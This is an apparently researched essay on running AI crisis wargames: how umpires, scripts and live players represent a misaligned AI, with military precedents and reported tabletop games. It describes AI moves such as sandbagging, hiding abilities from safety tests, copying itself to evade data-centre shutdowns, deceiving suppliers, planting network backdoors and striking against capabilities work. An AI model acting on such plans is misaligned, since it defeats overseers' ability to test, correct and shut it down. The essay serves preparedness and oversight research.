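Intelligence Rising began with almost no rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version in which players chose their own roles and did whatever they liked within the time available. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes using random numbers, so the results depended heavily on the facilitator's own picture of how the world works. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, China about to found a small city on Mars, and artificial general intelligence already developed. Informed sources in the game put their confidence in its safety at anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent.

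The designers added more structure from 2019. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games of this later version, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually two teams play the US and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two actions of any kind and divides its AI researchers among projects. All the teams commit to their choices before the facilitator resolves any actions.

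According to the players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the game master rolls several six-sided dice for each action. A 5 or 6 is a success, so each die has a one-in-three chance. If a single success is enough, a team rolling three dice has about a 70 per cent chance of succeeding.

No team plays the AI. Advanced AI appears as a technology tree, a chart of inventions in which each one makes later ones possible. New uses of AI bring "concerns", harmful effects that the designers listed in advance and that players can try to reduce. At the top of the tree, a team can build either a goal-driven general AI or a broad collection of AI services. The facilitator then rolls dice to decide whether the system is safe. If several teams reach this point together, the facilitator rolls separately for each, and one unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone.

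For most of the game, the AI is something the players build, steal and compete over. A check at the end determines whether it behaves well. Intelligence Rising is good evidence of how a facilitator can improvise the world's reaction to what players do, but it offers much less guidance on how an umpire should play an AI that lies to its developers for four turns.

The facilitators' way of handling awkward actions is still worth copying, because it breaks one large judgement into smaller ones. When the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitators may require an additional roll to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of influence to represent a legal challenge by the company. An umpire can do the same when an AI tries to conceal its abilities from a safety test. For example, the AI might succeed only if the test misses those abilities and nobody compares the results with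 last month's. If each of these has an even chance, the AI succeeds one time in four, which is probably lower than an umpire's instinctive estimate.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues are frank about their method's limitations. The same people designed the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they acknowledge that they push its stories in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to. They recruit new facilitators through professional networks, and the three in the study are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. These three also regularly compare notes, so their impressions aren't independent. Ruling on the spot is hard because players can try anything, from speculative AI research to diplomacy between great powers. The facilitators also differ over how to decide how safe an advanced AI is, which is the most important ruling in a game about misalignment.

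An umpire who wants to improvise an AI as an opponent needs four things in writing before play: the AI's goals in order, what it can currently do, what resources it has and what it knows. What the AI knows is the easiest to get wrong, because the umpire reads every team's orders, including the secret ones, and will find them very hard to forget when choosing the AI's next move. If the AI keeps leaving a computer one turn before the inspectors arrive, that suggests the umpire is drawing on those orders. The umpire can largely prevent this by writing down the AI's move before opening the other teams' sheets.

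Umpires can also get too attached to the AI. Weuve and colleagues warn that control staff who play the opposing side may lose sight of who they work for, and either "go native" or try to win when they shouldn't. Conversely, when the players are struggling and time is short, a kind umpire may have the AI make a mistake it would never make.

An umpire can also tell the players too little. In the games Rubel describes, umpires with little time told commanders how much of their force they had lost but not why, and dismissed further questions as too tactical. Rubel argues that this is not a realistic fog of war, because a real commander would have known more. In an AI crisis game, the company shouldn't learn that a copy of the AI exists until it finds evidence. But if the company orders its engineers to switch off a server, they can walk over and check whether the lights are out, and the umpire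 should tell the company's team what they see.

### One person choosing the move and judging it

In *Adjudication* (2011), Downes-Martin explains why umpires dominate the military wargames they run. He doesn't discuss AI, but this dominance matters most when the umpire also chooses the AI's moves.

In battles between small units, umpires can use physics and statistics from millennia of fighting to estimate what might happen. They then either roll dice or choose the result that best serves the purpose of the game. Nobody has comparable knowledge of an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, for example, because there has hardly ever been one. The umpires must therefore decide what could happen before they decide what did, and they know no more about it than the players do. They also decide what each team hears. In effect, they make up the rules as they go along, which makes them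 the dominant players.

In his view, expert advisers don't remove the difficulty, because nobody has experience of a situation that has never occurred. If the umpires' experts do know more than the players, he asks, why aren't the experts playing? He adds that confidence is a poor guide to who should make the rulings. In the psychological research he cites, the least competent people rate themselves well above average, and experienced people tend to overestimate their control over events.

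When the umpire controls a misaligned AI, the umpire's assumptions about what it can do may shape the game without anyone noticing or challenging them. An umpire who believes that an advanced AI can talk anyone into anything might have it try to persuade the energy minister, rule that it succeeds, and tell the other teams that the minister has changed sides. An umpire who thinks such persuasion is science fiction would never have the AI try it. A live AI player might at least try it anyway, which would force the sceptical umpire to give a reason for refusing.

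In *Adjudication* (2013), the published version of the objection, Downes-Martin directs it at games that explore new situations, not games that teach officers about well-understood ones. An AI crisis is new even when the game is meant to teach, so this exception probably doesn't help much.

The 2011 talk points out that when a game is about how one side copes with an opponent's capabilities, the person playing the opponent doesn't need to think like the opponent and can be as dangerous as those capabilities allow. An umpire can play an AI this way. But if the players are supposed to work out what the AI wants, they will be studying the umpire's ideas about how AIs think.

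The objection also applies to scripts, because their writer has to make the same guesses. But the writer puts those guesses on paper before anyone plays, so a colleague who thinks the persuasion of the energy minister is absurd can say so a week before the game, when it is still easy to change.

Some of these guesses are what wargamers call a "hand wave". In Rubel's definition, the umpires let something happen that breaks the rules or the laws of physics because they are viewing the game at too high a level. They might assume a capability that nobody has demonstrated, or skip the logistics. His example is a brigade of marines that joins up with its equipment at sea without anyone asking how. The equivalent in an AI game is "the AI takes over the factories", which ignores that people still have to deliver parts and that someone on site could use the off switch. Human teams can benefit from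 hand waves too, as when an umpire lets a government shut down every data centre in the country within a week.

Rubel accepts that a hand wave can be legitimate in a game about capabilities that don't exist yet, as long as the staff keep track of what they assumed. Most crisis games about AI are of this kind. In RAND's second briefing, for example, agents take control of factories. That assumption is harmless in an exercise about what officials would want to do next, unless somebody later cites the exercise as evidence that AI agents can take control of factories.

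### Checks on the umpire

Rubel's remedy for hand-waved rulings is to make umpires record the main assumptions behind each one. This takes a minute. For the ruling that the copied AI survived, the note might read: "Assumed the payment system needs no second signature below $5,000. Assumed nobody reads the bill before the end of the month. Gave it 60 per cent." After the game, an accountant can check both assumptions. If the second is wrong, everyone knows which later events to distrust. The umpire should write down the percentage before rolling, so that the result can't influence it.

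The staff can also divide the work, with one member choosing the AI's move and another, who hasn't discussed it with the first, deciding whether it succeeds. If there are enough people, a panel of two or three can make the ruling. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that some games appoint separate adjudicators when players might otherwise doubt the facilitator's objectivity. A panel should catch one person's odd ideas about AI, but not ideas that all its members share. An engineer, a former official and somebody who thinks the whole scenario is unlikely are therefore a better check than three friends from the same research institute. Because a panel takes longer, a sensible compromise is to call it only for rulings that could end the game or completely change its course.

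Downes-Martin proposes treating the umpires and their advisers as players and studying them in the same way. He recommends paying less attention to what people decided and more to what they believed, what message they meant to send and what message the other side received. A 2009 nuclear wargame at the Naval War College collected this information from the players but not from the umpires, so it didn't test his remedy. He thinks including the umpires would be easy.

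Burns and colleagues suggest using move sheets and short surveys after each move to record what players intended and how they interpreted the other side. This would suit an umpire-controlled AI well, because players can easily misread a hidden AI's moves. The umpire can fill in the same sheet on the AI's behalf. Suppose the umpire writes, "The AI has gone quiet because it knows about the investigation", while the company writes, "Our shutdown worked." The two sheets show that the players have misread the AI. The staff can then check whether the players had a fair chance of reading it correctly, since the mistake was the umpire's if the umpire gave them no clue.

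Players can help with the checking after the game. In the debriefs of the early Intelligence Rising games, the facilitator revealed whatever had been hidden, and players were asked to record any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. Avin and colleagues considered this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. It works best if players write down their objections before the discussion starts, because few people like telling a facilitator that the AI was played unfairly.

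## How the AI responds to what the other players do

An AI whose goal is to keep running will change its plans when people try to switch it off, and they will then have to change theirs. Nobody seems to have measured this kind of adaptation in a game about AI. The best evidence comes from military wargames, especially a large American exercise in which the opposing side adapted so well that the staff stopped it from adapting further.

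### The adaptation loop

The AI adapts to the other players in a loop of four steps. Whoever acts for the AI observes what has changed, infers what the humans intend, revises the AI's plan and acts. The humans respond, and the loop starts again.

Suppose a company changes all its engineers' passwords on a Sunday night. The AI side notices that the passwords it stole no longer work. Companies rarely do routine work on a Sunday night, so somebody probably suspects the AI. The AI side therefore gives up the engineers' accounts and starts operating through the billing system.

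A rule can easily leave out the inference. For example, "if the passwords change, use the billing system" produces the same move on that Sunday, but also after an ordinary password change in March, when moving would be a needless risk.

The length of a turn limits how often the AI can respond to the other players. In the session that Adler describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, each round covered a few months, so an AI player who acts once a round responds to the humans only a few times a year. A real AI might respond within seconds. The umpire can partly make up for this by letting the AI player add a condition to a move, such as "if the company starts an investigation, stop copying files", and checking with the player before carrying out the move.

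### An example: disconnecting data centres

In this invented example, officials believe copies of a rogue model are running in five data centres. At 2 p.m. they order four of the operators to disconnect from the internet at 6 p.m. They leave the fifth online so that investigators can watch for copies moving there. Only the officials and the investigators know about this trap. One operator emails the AI company to ask whether the order is genuine, and the model can read the company's email.

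If the AI follows a fixed script, it can't respond to what the players do. In a briefing written weeks ago, the staff tell the officials that copies of the model are running in eleven countries, whether the officials have disconnected forty data centres or done nothing. The officials can still find out whether they have the legal power to order the disconnection and who would telephone the operators, but not whether the order would have worked. Some of them will probably conclude from the briefing that disconnecting data centres is useless. Smith and colleagues' Robot Insurgency exercise carries a similar risk because its second briefing is fixed.

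With a branching script, the staff have foreseen that officials might disconnect data centres, and have written that the copies will then try to move to any data centre still online. When the officials leave the fifth one online as a trap, the copies move there and the investigators trace them. The officials are pleased, but their plan has worked against an AI scripted to move to any available data centre. They don't know whether an AI would have suspected a trap, because the scriptwriter never thought of one.

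More branches would help only with actions that the staff can foresee, and even government planners have guessed wrong. In *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, Ian Sullivan (2024), an American intelligence official who often plays the enemy commander, describes a 1982 exercise that simulated a Soviet nuclear attack. Ronald Reagan played himself in one of its two runs. The plans for keeping the government going assumed that the President would board an airborne command post, but Reagan refused and stayed in the White House.

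An improvising umpire could cope with a stubborn President, but has read the officials' orders and knows about their trap at the fifth data centre. If the AI avoids that data centre, the officials may suspect that the umpire used this knowledge. If the AI walks into the trap, the umpire may have been trying too hard to be fair. Even the umpire can't be sure what the AI would have done if the umpire hadn't known about the trap. The officials can learn how the rest of their plan stands up to a sensible response, but the game can't properly test the trap, which is the cleverest part of the plan.

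A live AI player knows only what the umpire passes on. At two o'clock in the story, the umpire hands over a note about the operator's email, which gives the player four hours to get a copy of the AI out to a sixth site. At six, the player learns from a second note that four data centres have gone offline and the fifth is working normally. A suspicious player might leave a worthless copy in the fifth to keep the investigators busy, and go quiet everywhere else. A less suspicious player might move into the fifth without realising it is a trap. In the debrief, the officials can find out that an email gave away their order, and whether the player recognised the trap. But they have tested their plan against only one person, and a real AI might respond quite differently.

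A live AI player can't respond to an email that the umpire forgets to mention. The player also can't respond in time if the teams submit their moves simultaneously and the player learns of an order to take the data centres offline only in the next briefing, after it has been carried out. If an order takes time to carry out and the AI could learn of it in the meantime, the umpire should interrupt the turn and let the AI player respond.

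### Information the AI side should not have

An umpire who writes down the AI's move before reading the other teams' orders protects their secrets, but also stops the AI from responding to that turn's events. In a game that depends on quick responses, two members of the control staff can share the job. One reads everything and writes down only what the AI could observe. The other sees only those notes and chooses the AI's next move.

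The wording of this summary matters because "they have left the fifth data centre online" suggests a deliberate choice, while "the fifth data centre is working normally" does not. The person choosing the AI's moves now has almost the same job as a live AI player, except that the staff can still tell that person to keep the story on course.

Live players can know too much as well. During one wargame, official observers asked Sullivan, whose team was playing the enemy, how much better his team was than the real enemy would be. He said it was probably better, because it understood the American side as well as its own. He had seen the Americans fight so many of these games that he could have taken over as their commander.

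An AI player who has taken part in several runs will know where officials tend to hesitate. It is fair for the player to use general knowledge of how governments behave, since a model trained on a vast amount of human writing would know a lot about that. But the player shouldn't exploit a particular minister's habit of backing down when anyone mentions hospitals if the only evidence for it comes from an earlier run. The organisers can use a new AI player when the same officials return, or ask the player to justify a move by naming something the AI has seen.

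### The military case for a thinking opponent

Military gamers usually call their own side Blue and the enemy Red, and they have long argued about how much freedom Red should have. CIMSEC's *Being "Red"*, a history of playing the Soviet side at the US Naval War College, dates the start of wargaming there to autumn 1886. That autumn, William McCarty Little, a retired navy lieutenant, lectured on a game about a duel between two ships. He joined the faculty in 1887 and developed two-sided games there, according to *Trends in Modern War Gaming* (Brightman and Dewey, 2014). Sullivan quotes McCarty Little's view that a good game needs "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room", waiting to exploit every mistake.

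Present-day commanders make a similar case. Sullivan quotes General John Hyten, then the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, as saying that a new American concept for fighting wars "failed miserably" in a wargame. The Red team had studied the United States for 20 years and knew what Blue would do before Blue did it. In guidance that CIMSEC reproduces, a commandant of the US Marine Corps said the greatest gap in leaders' training was arguably the lack of practice in making decisions against a thinking enemy.

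Captain Dale Rielage, a senior member of the US Pacific Fleet's in-house opposing team, describes how an enemy thinks in Proceedings' *An Open Letter to the U.S. Navy from Red* (2017). One of the enemy's first tasks is to work out what Blue assumes about his forces. He then does everything he can to encourage those assumptions, and attacks with his second-best weapon because Blue has prepared for the best one.

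Sometimes the Red player's best move is to do nothing. If Blue has moved its ships into a position that it can't hold for long, Red can wait until Blue either withdraws or takes the political risk of starting the war. In the data-centre example, an AI player could likewise wait for the officials to reconnect the four data centres, where copies of the AI are still running. Banks and hospitals probably rely on those centres, so the officials will have to reconnect them eventually. A scriptwriter could think of this too, but may be reluctant to write a briefing in which nothing happens.

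Most of these witnesses have played Red or championed wargaming, so they have some reason to think that a good Red matters. None of them describes playing the same game against a scripted enemy. When a plan fails against a thinking opponent, the failure reveals a weakness, but a careful scriptwriter might have found the same one. The thinking opponent's main advantage probably comes in the next turn, when Blue has fixed that weakness and somebody has to look for another.

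### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, US Joint Forces Command held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise to test new ideas about how to win wars quickly. In the scenario, set in 2007, Blue was an American force and Red controlled part of a fictional country on the Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, played Red's commander. *Rigged War Game Exposed U.S. Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (National Security Archive, 2024) recounts that his report on the exercise became public only in 2024, after a 2013 request.

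*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2002) gives an example of the adaptation loop. Van Riper couldn't see Blue's plans, and filters removed Blue's true positions from the screens he used to follow his own units. He could see that Blue had moved major forces into the Gulf. Blue had also sent him eight demands with a deadline of 27 July, and his two attempts to open talks had failed. He inferred that Blue would attack at the deadline.

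On 26 July he rehearsed a strike of his own, using about two-thirds of the aircraft he would need and keeping them over land. Blue didn't react. Early the next morning, a second group of Blue amphibious ships came through the straits, and he decided to strike first. Red attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and defeated the simulated American battle group in ten minutes.

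The control staff then reduced the losses. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience had assessed the damage ship by ship, but the staff ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that the staff had worked backwards from the minimum number of ships Blue needed to carry on. Gary Anderson, who was on the Red team, and Dave Dilegge write in *Six Rules for Wargaming* (2015) that the staff restored Blue's fleet several times, each time taking away some of Red's capabilities, until Blue could hold its own.

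From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions to his chief of staff. The staff had Red switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could attack them, and planned to turn off any that survived. When Blue lacked the troops to take four islands, the staff scripted a surrender on two of them. Blue couldn't find Van Riper's character, so the staff scripted his whereabouts every day until his planned death on 9 August.

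These restrictions affected different parts of the loop, and each could easily recur in a game about AI:

| What a live opponent needs | What happened to Red | How it could happen to an AI player |
|---|---|---|
| News of the other side | The staff didn't update the news reports before play began | The umpire forgets to pass on the operator's email |
| Freedom to choose a plan | The exercise director ruled that using chemical weapons didn't fit the Red commander's character | The staff announce that this AI would never bribe anyone, though its briefing doesn't say so |
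| Permission to act | Red couldn't start major attacks at night, because there were too few staff to run Blue's side | The umpire puts off the AI's move because the government team is busy |
| A fair result | The staff counted only four ships as sunk | The umpire rules that a shutdown worked because the next briefing depends on it |

According to Anderson and Dilegge, the defence at the time was that the live exercises had to continue, because real forces were training to a timetable alongside the simulation and needed a Blue fleet that was still afloat. One message reproduced in Van Riper's report supports this to some extent, since it refers to a real-world event driving the simulations. Sullivan is less charitable and blames commanders who insisted that such a defeat could never happen, though both explanations may be true.

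The timetable is a good reason to restore the ships, but it doesn't excuse how the command used the results. The staff had promised Red that the analysis would mention the earlier runs, but Anderson and Dilegge write that it didn't. The command's deputy commander then claimed that the exercise had validated the new concepts. Van Riper thought it could count only as a training exercise. He was hardly a neutral witness, but Proceedings quotes the final report as saying that the staff had boxed in Red "to the point where the end state was scripted".

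A live AI player, too, can adapt only as far as the control staff allow. Organisers who announce a thinking AI may regret it if the AI wins a few hours before a minister is due to join. They can restart the game honestly by recording the AI's victory as the end of one run and beginning another. Before the new run, the losing team should explain how it lost, as Rielage recommends for any destroyed unit that the staff return to play. If the staff can't let the human teams lose at all, they shouldn't call the event a wargame. A group of experienced wargamers takes this view in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), which reserves the word for events that Blue can lose.

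Players sometimes hold back even when the staff haven't restricted them. A member of one opposing team told Rielage that the team's unspoken duties included not annoying the senior officer taking part. Someone playing the AI opposite a real minister may feel the same way. During a break, the umpire can ask that player in private whether there is a move he or she would have made against anyone else.

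### When adaptation gets in the way

Some organisers may not want a thinking AI because their players have come to practise a procedure, and this is often a good reason. The Naval War College's *About Wargaming* distinguishes a wargame from an exercise, which it defines as an activity in which people rehearse specific sets of procedures. For example, data centre staff might be learning to check that a shutdown order is genuine, disconnect the servers, save the logs and report back within an hour. If the AI forges a second order in the first five minutes, they may never get to practise saving the logs.

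Rielage took part in a naval event of this kind and compares it to batting practice, with Red as the pitching machine. Red posed a consistent, limited threat while Blue worked through a new concept. He considered this important work. But the briefings on the event were shortened for more senior audiences, and the version that reached four-star officers implied that Blue had beaten an enemy free to act as it liked. Rielage's team believed that such an enemy could have made the concept fail.

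The value of an AI that adapts also depends on the kind of crisis. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control. Accidents can include automated systems competing for electricity or money faster than people can intervene. The paper proposes a response that works like a circuit breaker for accidents, and escalating measures for an adversarial AI. A script can represent most accidents well enough, because nothing is trying to get round the circuit breaker. It is much less suitable for practising escalation, because the officials' second measure should depend on how the AI responded to the first.

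Players need to know how to disconnect a data centre before they can learn much from an AI that tries to stop them. The organisers can start with a scripted AI and let it adapt once the team can complete the procedure reliably. If they stop after the scripted stage, the first page of their report should state that the AI did not try to avoid the shutdown.

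## Surprise, and playing an AI cleverer than the people in the room

An AI's move can surprise the players, who don't know what the staff have prepared, or the designers, who do. A script is enough to surprise the players. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the second briefing reveals that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. This may well have surprised players who had spent the first turn blaming a foreign government, but it can't have surprised Smith and colleagues, who already knew what the briefing contained.

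The AI can surprise the game's designers only if someone else chooses its moves. Designers can script only the moves they have thought of, and dice only pick from a list that someone wrote. An umpire who improvises may surprise the colleagues who planned the game, but the same umpire then decides whether the improvised move works.

Officials who are practising how to react to bad news lose little if the designers saw it coming, but an organiser who wants to find out what the planners have overlooked needs an AI move that they didn't foresee. Before play, each designer can write down the ten AI moves they think most likely and seal the list, so that the organiser can check afterwards whether the game produced a surprise. Without the lists, the designers will think in hindsight that they expected nearly everything.

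People who took part in AI games have reported several unexpected moves by live AI players. Most of these accounts are only a few sentences long, and they aren't a fair sample, since hardly anyone writes up a game in which the AI did what everybody expected.

### Moves that live AI players have thought of

In *AI 2027*, the forecast behind the AI Futures exercises, a misaligned model called Agent-4 quietly undermines the people overseeing it and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. In one exercise, however, the AIs were all misaligned but refused to build a superintelligence because they didn't think they could control it.

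The only account of this game is one sentence in a comment under Manheim's essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, which argues that AI systems have little reason to help build more capable ones, since a company will discard each model once it has a better one. The comment reports that such a refusal had already happened in "one of our tabletop exercises". The commenter is probably one of the AI Futures organisers, because others in the discussion then shared stories from that group's games.

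The refusal contradicts the organisers' own scenario, so it may well have surprised them. But a well-read scriptwriter could also have used the idea. *AI 2027 Response*, a reader's critique, also doubts that Agent-4 would be eager to create its replacement. It gives a 58.2 per cent chance that sabotage or deliberate underperformance would delay Agent-5 by at least three months if Agent-4 thought it couldn't align Agent-5 well enough. Another commenter on Manheim's essay pointed to a 2023 paper with the same idea. The AI players may have read the same things.

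A surprising move can also be a bad one. Commenters objected that an AI might expect a rival company's AI to go ahead anyway, or that an AI slightly cleverer than people might work out how to control its successor. It might also find ways to improve itself gradually while remaining the same AI, and developers could try to train the refusal out of it. An umpire who first hears such a move mid-round has only a few minutes to think of these objections.

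In another game, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know it. Whenever the Western teams tried to draw out its abilities, it said it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its true level. This horrified them because they assumed it was misaligned. After the game, the AI player explained that it had been ensuring a smooth transition to a world with advanced AI. A scriptwriter probably wouldn't have made an aligned AI sandbag, because sandbagging is the classic symptom of misalignment.

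In a third game, an American AI went on strike after the Trump administration took over its company. It refused to work on further capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, but it was willing to sabotage China's progress in the meantime. A player in what seems to be the same game doubted that it was realistic, because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values. That is a fair complaint about the game, but the strike does follow from those values.

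### Two games about a pause

One player has described two AI Futures games with opposite endings. In the first, the humans won easily. The US government was more worried about AI and more competent than the player expects the real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the Americans to support it.

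In the second game, China was the worried and competent government. It considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. But it had little to offer the United States, which had far more computing power, and the AIs won easily.

Much of the player's success came from early persuasion. They concluded from this that a misaligned AI may follow its developer's rules and accept correction, but if it can influence the people who write the rules, they may rewrite them to match its values. The AI can then pursue those values without breaking a rule.

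In the same game, the US companies missed the AI's misalignment because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. The player thought that hardly any good tests for power-seeking and persuasion exist, because realistic situations for running them are difficult to build. It is easy to script the result that the tests found nothing, but an AI player who can explain why is more useful, since somebody might then write a better test.

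These games are weak evidence about how persuasive a real AI would be. When the AI's player persuades the President's player at the table, the persuasion is real, but the President's player faces no harm if the advice is bad. When the umpire simply rules that the AI has persuaded the President, no player has been persuaded. The debrief should separate the two cases, because players will remember both as "the AI convinced the President".

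### When the AI player misses a good move

People came up with all these moves, a limitation Adler acknowledged when he played the AI. A live AI player can represent an AI with different goals from the humans, but not one that is much cleverer than they are.

AI Futures players have missed moves that a reader could think of. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a committee discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and decides to restrict it, and Agent-4 fails to prevent this. A reader asked why it hadn't prepared. It could have planted a hidden way back into the company's network, let a competitor steal a copy of it and then blamed the competitor's AI, or leaked damaging information about the committee's more cautious members.

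One of the forecast's authors called this the best objection they had received so far. The author said none of it had happened in their wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. The author thought the first two plans might be too risky for Agent-4, and hoped the committee would reach its decision where Agent-4 couldn't see it. The reader pointed out that restricting an AI takes planning, coding and testing, which would be hard to hide from the AI in charge of cybersecurity.

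If the person playing the AI hasn't thought of the hidden way back after a shutdown, the company team's attempt to shut the AI down will probably succeed. The team may then recommend the same plan to a real company. They may not notice the problem, because they can't tell from their position in the game whether the plan was good or the AI's player was weak.

The human teams learn much more when the AI player finds a way past their precautions than when it finds nothing. If an ordinary person can think of a plan in half an hour, a superintelligence almost certainly can too. A successful plan therefore shows the teams a weakness in their precautions, provided that the umpire was right to let it work.

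### When the umpire lets the AI win

An umpire can make up for the AI player's limits by announcing that the AI has succeeded, perhaps with a briefing that reads "Despite your precautions, the model has escaped." This takes no ingenuity and works equally well in a scripted game.

A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. By the same reasoning, an umpire may be confident that a superintelligence would escape even if the umpire can't say how, and requiring an explanation would limit the AI to the umpire's own level.

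Comparing a superintelligence facing a government to a chess grandmaster facing a beginner is less helpful than it looks. Grandmasters usually beat beginners, but there is no similar record for superintelligences and governments. The two chess players also start with the same pieces, and a grandmaster with only a king left can't win, however badly the beginner plays. An umpire therefore needs to know what computers, money, contacts and time the AI has left before deciding that its intelligence will be enough.

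An unexplained escape also leaves the company's team unsure whether they should have changed the passwords sooner, watched the engineers more closely or never built the model. Some will conclude that nothing would have helped. That may be true, but the umpire assumed it rather than testing it in the game.

The two errors can occur in the same game. An AI player might miss an easy escape in the second round, and an umpire who feels the AI should be winning might allow it an impossible one in the fourth. Even if the game reached the right ending this way, the human teams would leave with too much confidence in their early precautions and too little in their later ones.

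### The worldwide shutdown

When the AI openly went rogue in the Washington exercise, the players shut down AI systems around the world, and one of them called the result a defeat.

Part of this defeat happened in play. The players carried out the shutdown too slowly to catch one very capable AI, though it is unclear whether a player or the umpire arranged its escape. They had also switched off every other AI that might have helped them fight it, because they assumed they had plenty of time to build safer ones. These findings are useful because they could prompt an official to ask how long a real shutdown would take and whether any trustworthy systems should stay on.

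The rest was the players' judgement that the hidden AI would probably win from there. They thought it might trick people, hack into more computers, or do something the players would never think of. The room was full of well-known AI thinkers and current and former officials, so their opinion deserves some weight. But many of them probably held it before the game, so the game shouldn't count as further evidence for it.

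The AI's earlier behaviour gives some reason to doubt that the surviving copy will make no more mistakes. In the discussion of Manheim's essay, one reader suggested that the first AIs to bid for power will tend to be those that most overestimate their chances. An AI that rebels openly and loses nearly all its computers may be one of these. The reply was that a strategic AI would wait until it was likely to win. If so, the open rebellion may have been a distraction, but somebody would need to have planned it that way.

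One more round would have let the teams play out some of what was left to judgement. The umpire could have given the AI's side a sheet listing the remaining computers, who owned them and what they were connected to. The AI's side would then have had to name its first step, while the human teams said what they were watching for. If the AI's side had tried to rent more computers, for example, it would have had to find somebody still renting them out after a worldwide shutdown.

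If there is no time for another round, the facilitator can ask everyone to write down, before the discussion, how likely the AI is to recover and what it would do first. If everyone writes "90 per cent" and leaves the second answer blank, the group is relying on the chess argument. An answer that half the group shares, such as a particular power station or software company, is worth investigating.

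### More time and more people

The simplest way to help the people playing the AI is to give them the scenario a week early. Three people who spend six hours each on the AI's options will have done 18 hours of thinking before the first half-hour round begins. The other teams' decisions will make some of their plans useless, but many of the AI's opportunities, such as its access to the company's network, exist from the start.

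The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* is a written scenario in which two rival companies are only a month behind the leader, and Agent-4 resists when the leader tries to shut it down. A writer who notices that the AI has missed an opportunity can change an earlier chapter, but a player in the third round of a game can't change earlier moves, so it helps to make some of the mistakes in rehearsal.

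An online crowd could produce far more ideas than three people, but crowds are bad at keeping secrets, and one member could ruin the game by telling a friend on the government team. A crowd that votes on the AI's moves may also prefer the entertaining ones. It would be safer for the organisers to consult the crowd before the game. They could publish a simplified version of the problem, collect suggestions and give the best ones to the AI player, who would still make every decision during the game.

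An AI system could also play the AI. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a related experiment from November 2025, in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-powered adversary in a fictional Arctic crisis. The institute used an off-the-shelf system with a little extra prompting, structured preparation and some measures of national priorities. It wanted to assess whether the system could credibly imitate a state, not to train the attachés or judge NATO's decisions.

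An AI system that plays a state well may not play a misaligned AI well. Its developer has probably trained it to avoid helping with crimes, so it may play the role too mildly. Its training data probably also includes *AI 2027* and many novels about robots, and if it repeats their plots it won't surprise the game's designers. For now, it is probably best to have the system draft twenty plans in the time a person needs for one, and let the person playing the AI choose among them. Some officials may still dislike asking a real AI to practise escaping.

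This should help the AI side find more of the moves that clever people could have found with a free weekend, such as the three that the reader of *AI 2027* suggested, but it does not make the AI side superintelligent.

### Private capability levels

The umpire can also represent superhuman abilities by giving the AI levels that rise from round to round. One designer who had played *The Endgame* proposed this for a successor. The AI's true abilities would be secret and grow faster and faster, until at about the sixth level it became almost unstoppable unless the whole world turned against it. The designer thought an even contest from the first turn would be boring and unrealistic.

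A higher level lets an ordinary idea work unusually well, but it doesn't give the AI player better ideas. At level two, an attempt to persuade an official might succeed on a roll of 5 or 6, a chance of one in three. At level four, it might succeed on a roll of 2 or higher, a chance of five in six. The AI player still has to decide whom to persuade and of what. These numbers belong in the capability schedule that the staff write before play.

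Secret levels can surprise the human teams but not the designers. The teams may discover too late that they are dealing with a much stronger AI than last month's. The top level also needs care, because the rules can make the AI unstoppable. That is a reasonable way to end a game if the staff want to see what governments do when they can no longer win, but it can't show whether governments can still win, because the rules have already decided that.

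### Asking how

Whoever chooses the AI's moves, the umpire can require a mechanism for every success, meaning a chain of steps from what the AI has to what it gets. This prevents most vague claims of success, but a strict version would again limit the AI to what somebody in the room can explain.

A reasonable compromise is to let the AI have skill that nobody can explain, but not information or access it had no way of getting. For example, a hidden copy that can use four university computers and wants forty might write to a supplier in a professor's name and ask to borrow equipment. Nobody at the table can write an email good enough to make the supplier skip the usual checks, but the umpire can accept that a superintelligence might. The umpire shouldn't accept that the copy knows the supplier's private telephone number unless it had a way to find it. The human teams still have a chance to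 interfere, because the supplier might ring the professor.

The umpire can then estimate each step separately, as with the AI that hides its abilities from a safety test. If the copy has to deceive the supplier, get the equipment connected and avoid attention for six months, and each step has an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has about a 51 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

That figure can mislead, because a superintelligence is unlikely to rely on one plan. If it had three plans, each with a 51 per cent chance of success, at least one would work about 88 per cent of the time. This assumes that the plans fail independently and that a failure doesn't alert anyone. If all three depend on the same university's electricity, a caretaker who turns it off can stop them all. The umpire can let the AI side submit several plans, but should ask what they have in common before rolling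 for each.

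## Repeating a game and comparing its runs

Suppose an organiser runs the same AI game twice. In the first run the company shuts the AI down, and in the second the AI escapes. The company may have been slower in the second run, the person playing the AI may have had a better idea, the umpire may have been more generous to the AI, or the AI may have had luckier dice rolls. Comparing the two endings won't teach anyone much until the organiser knows which of these made the difference.

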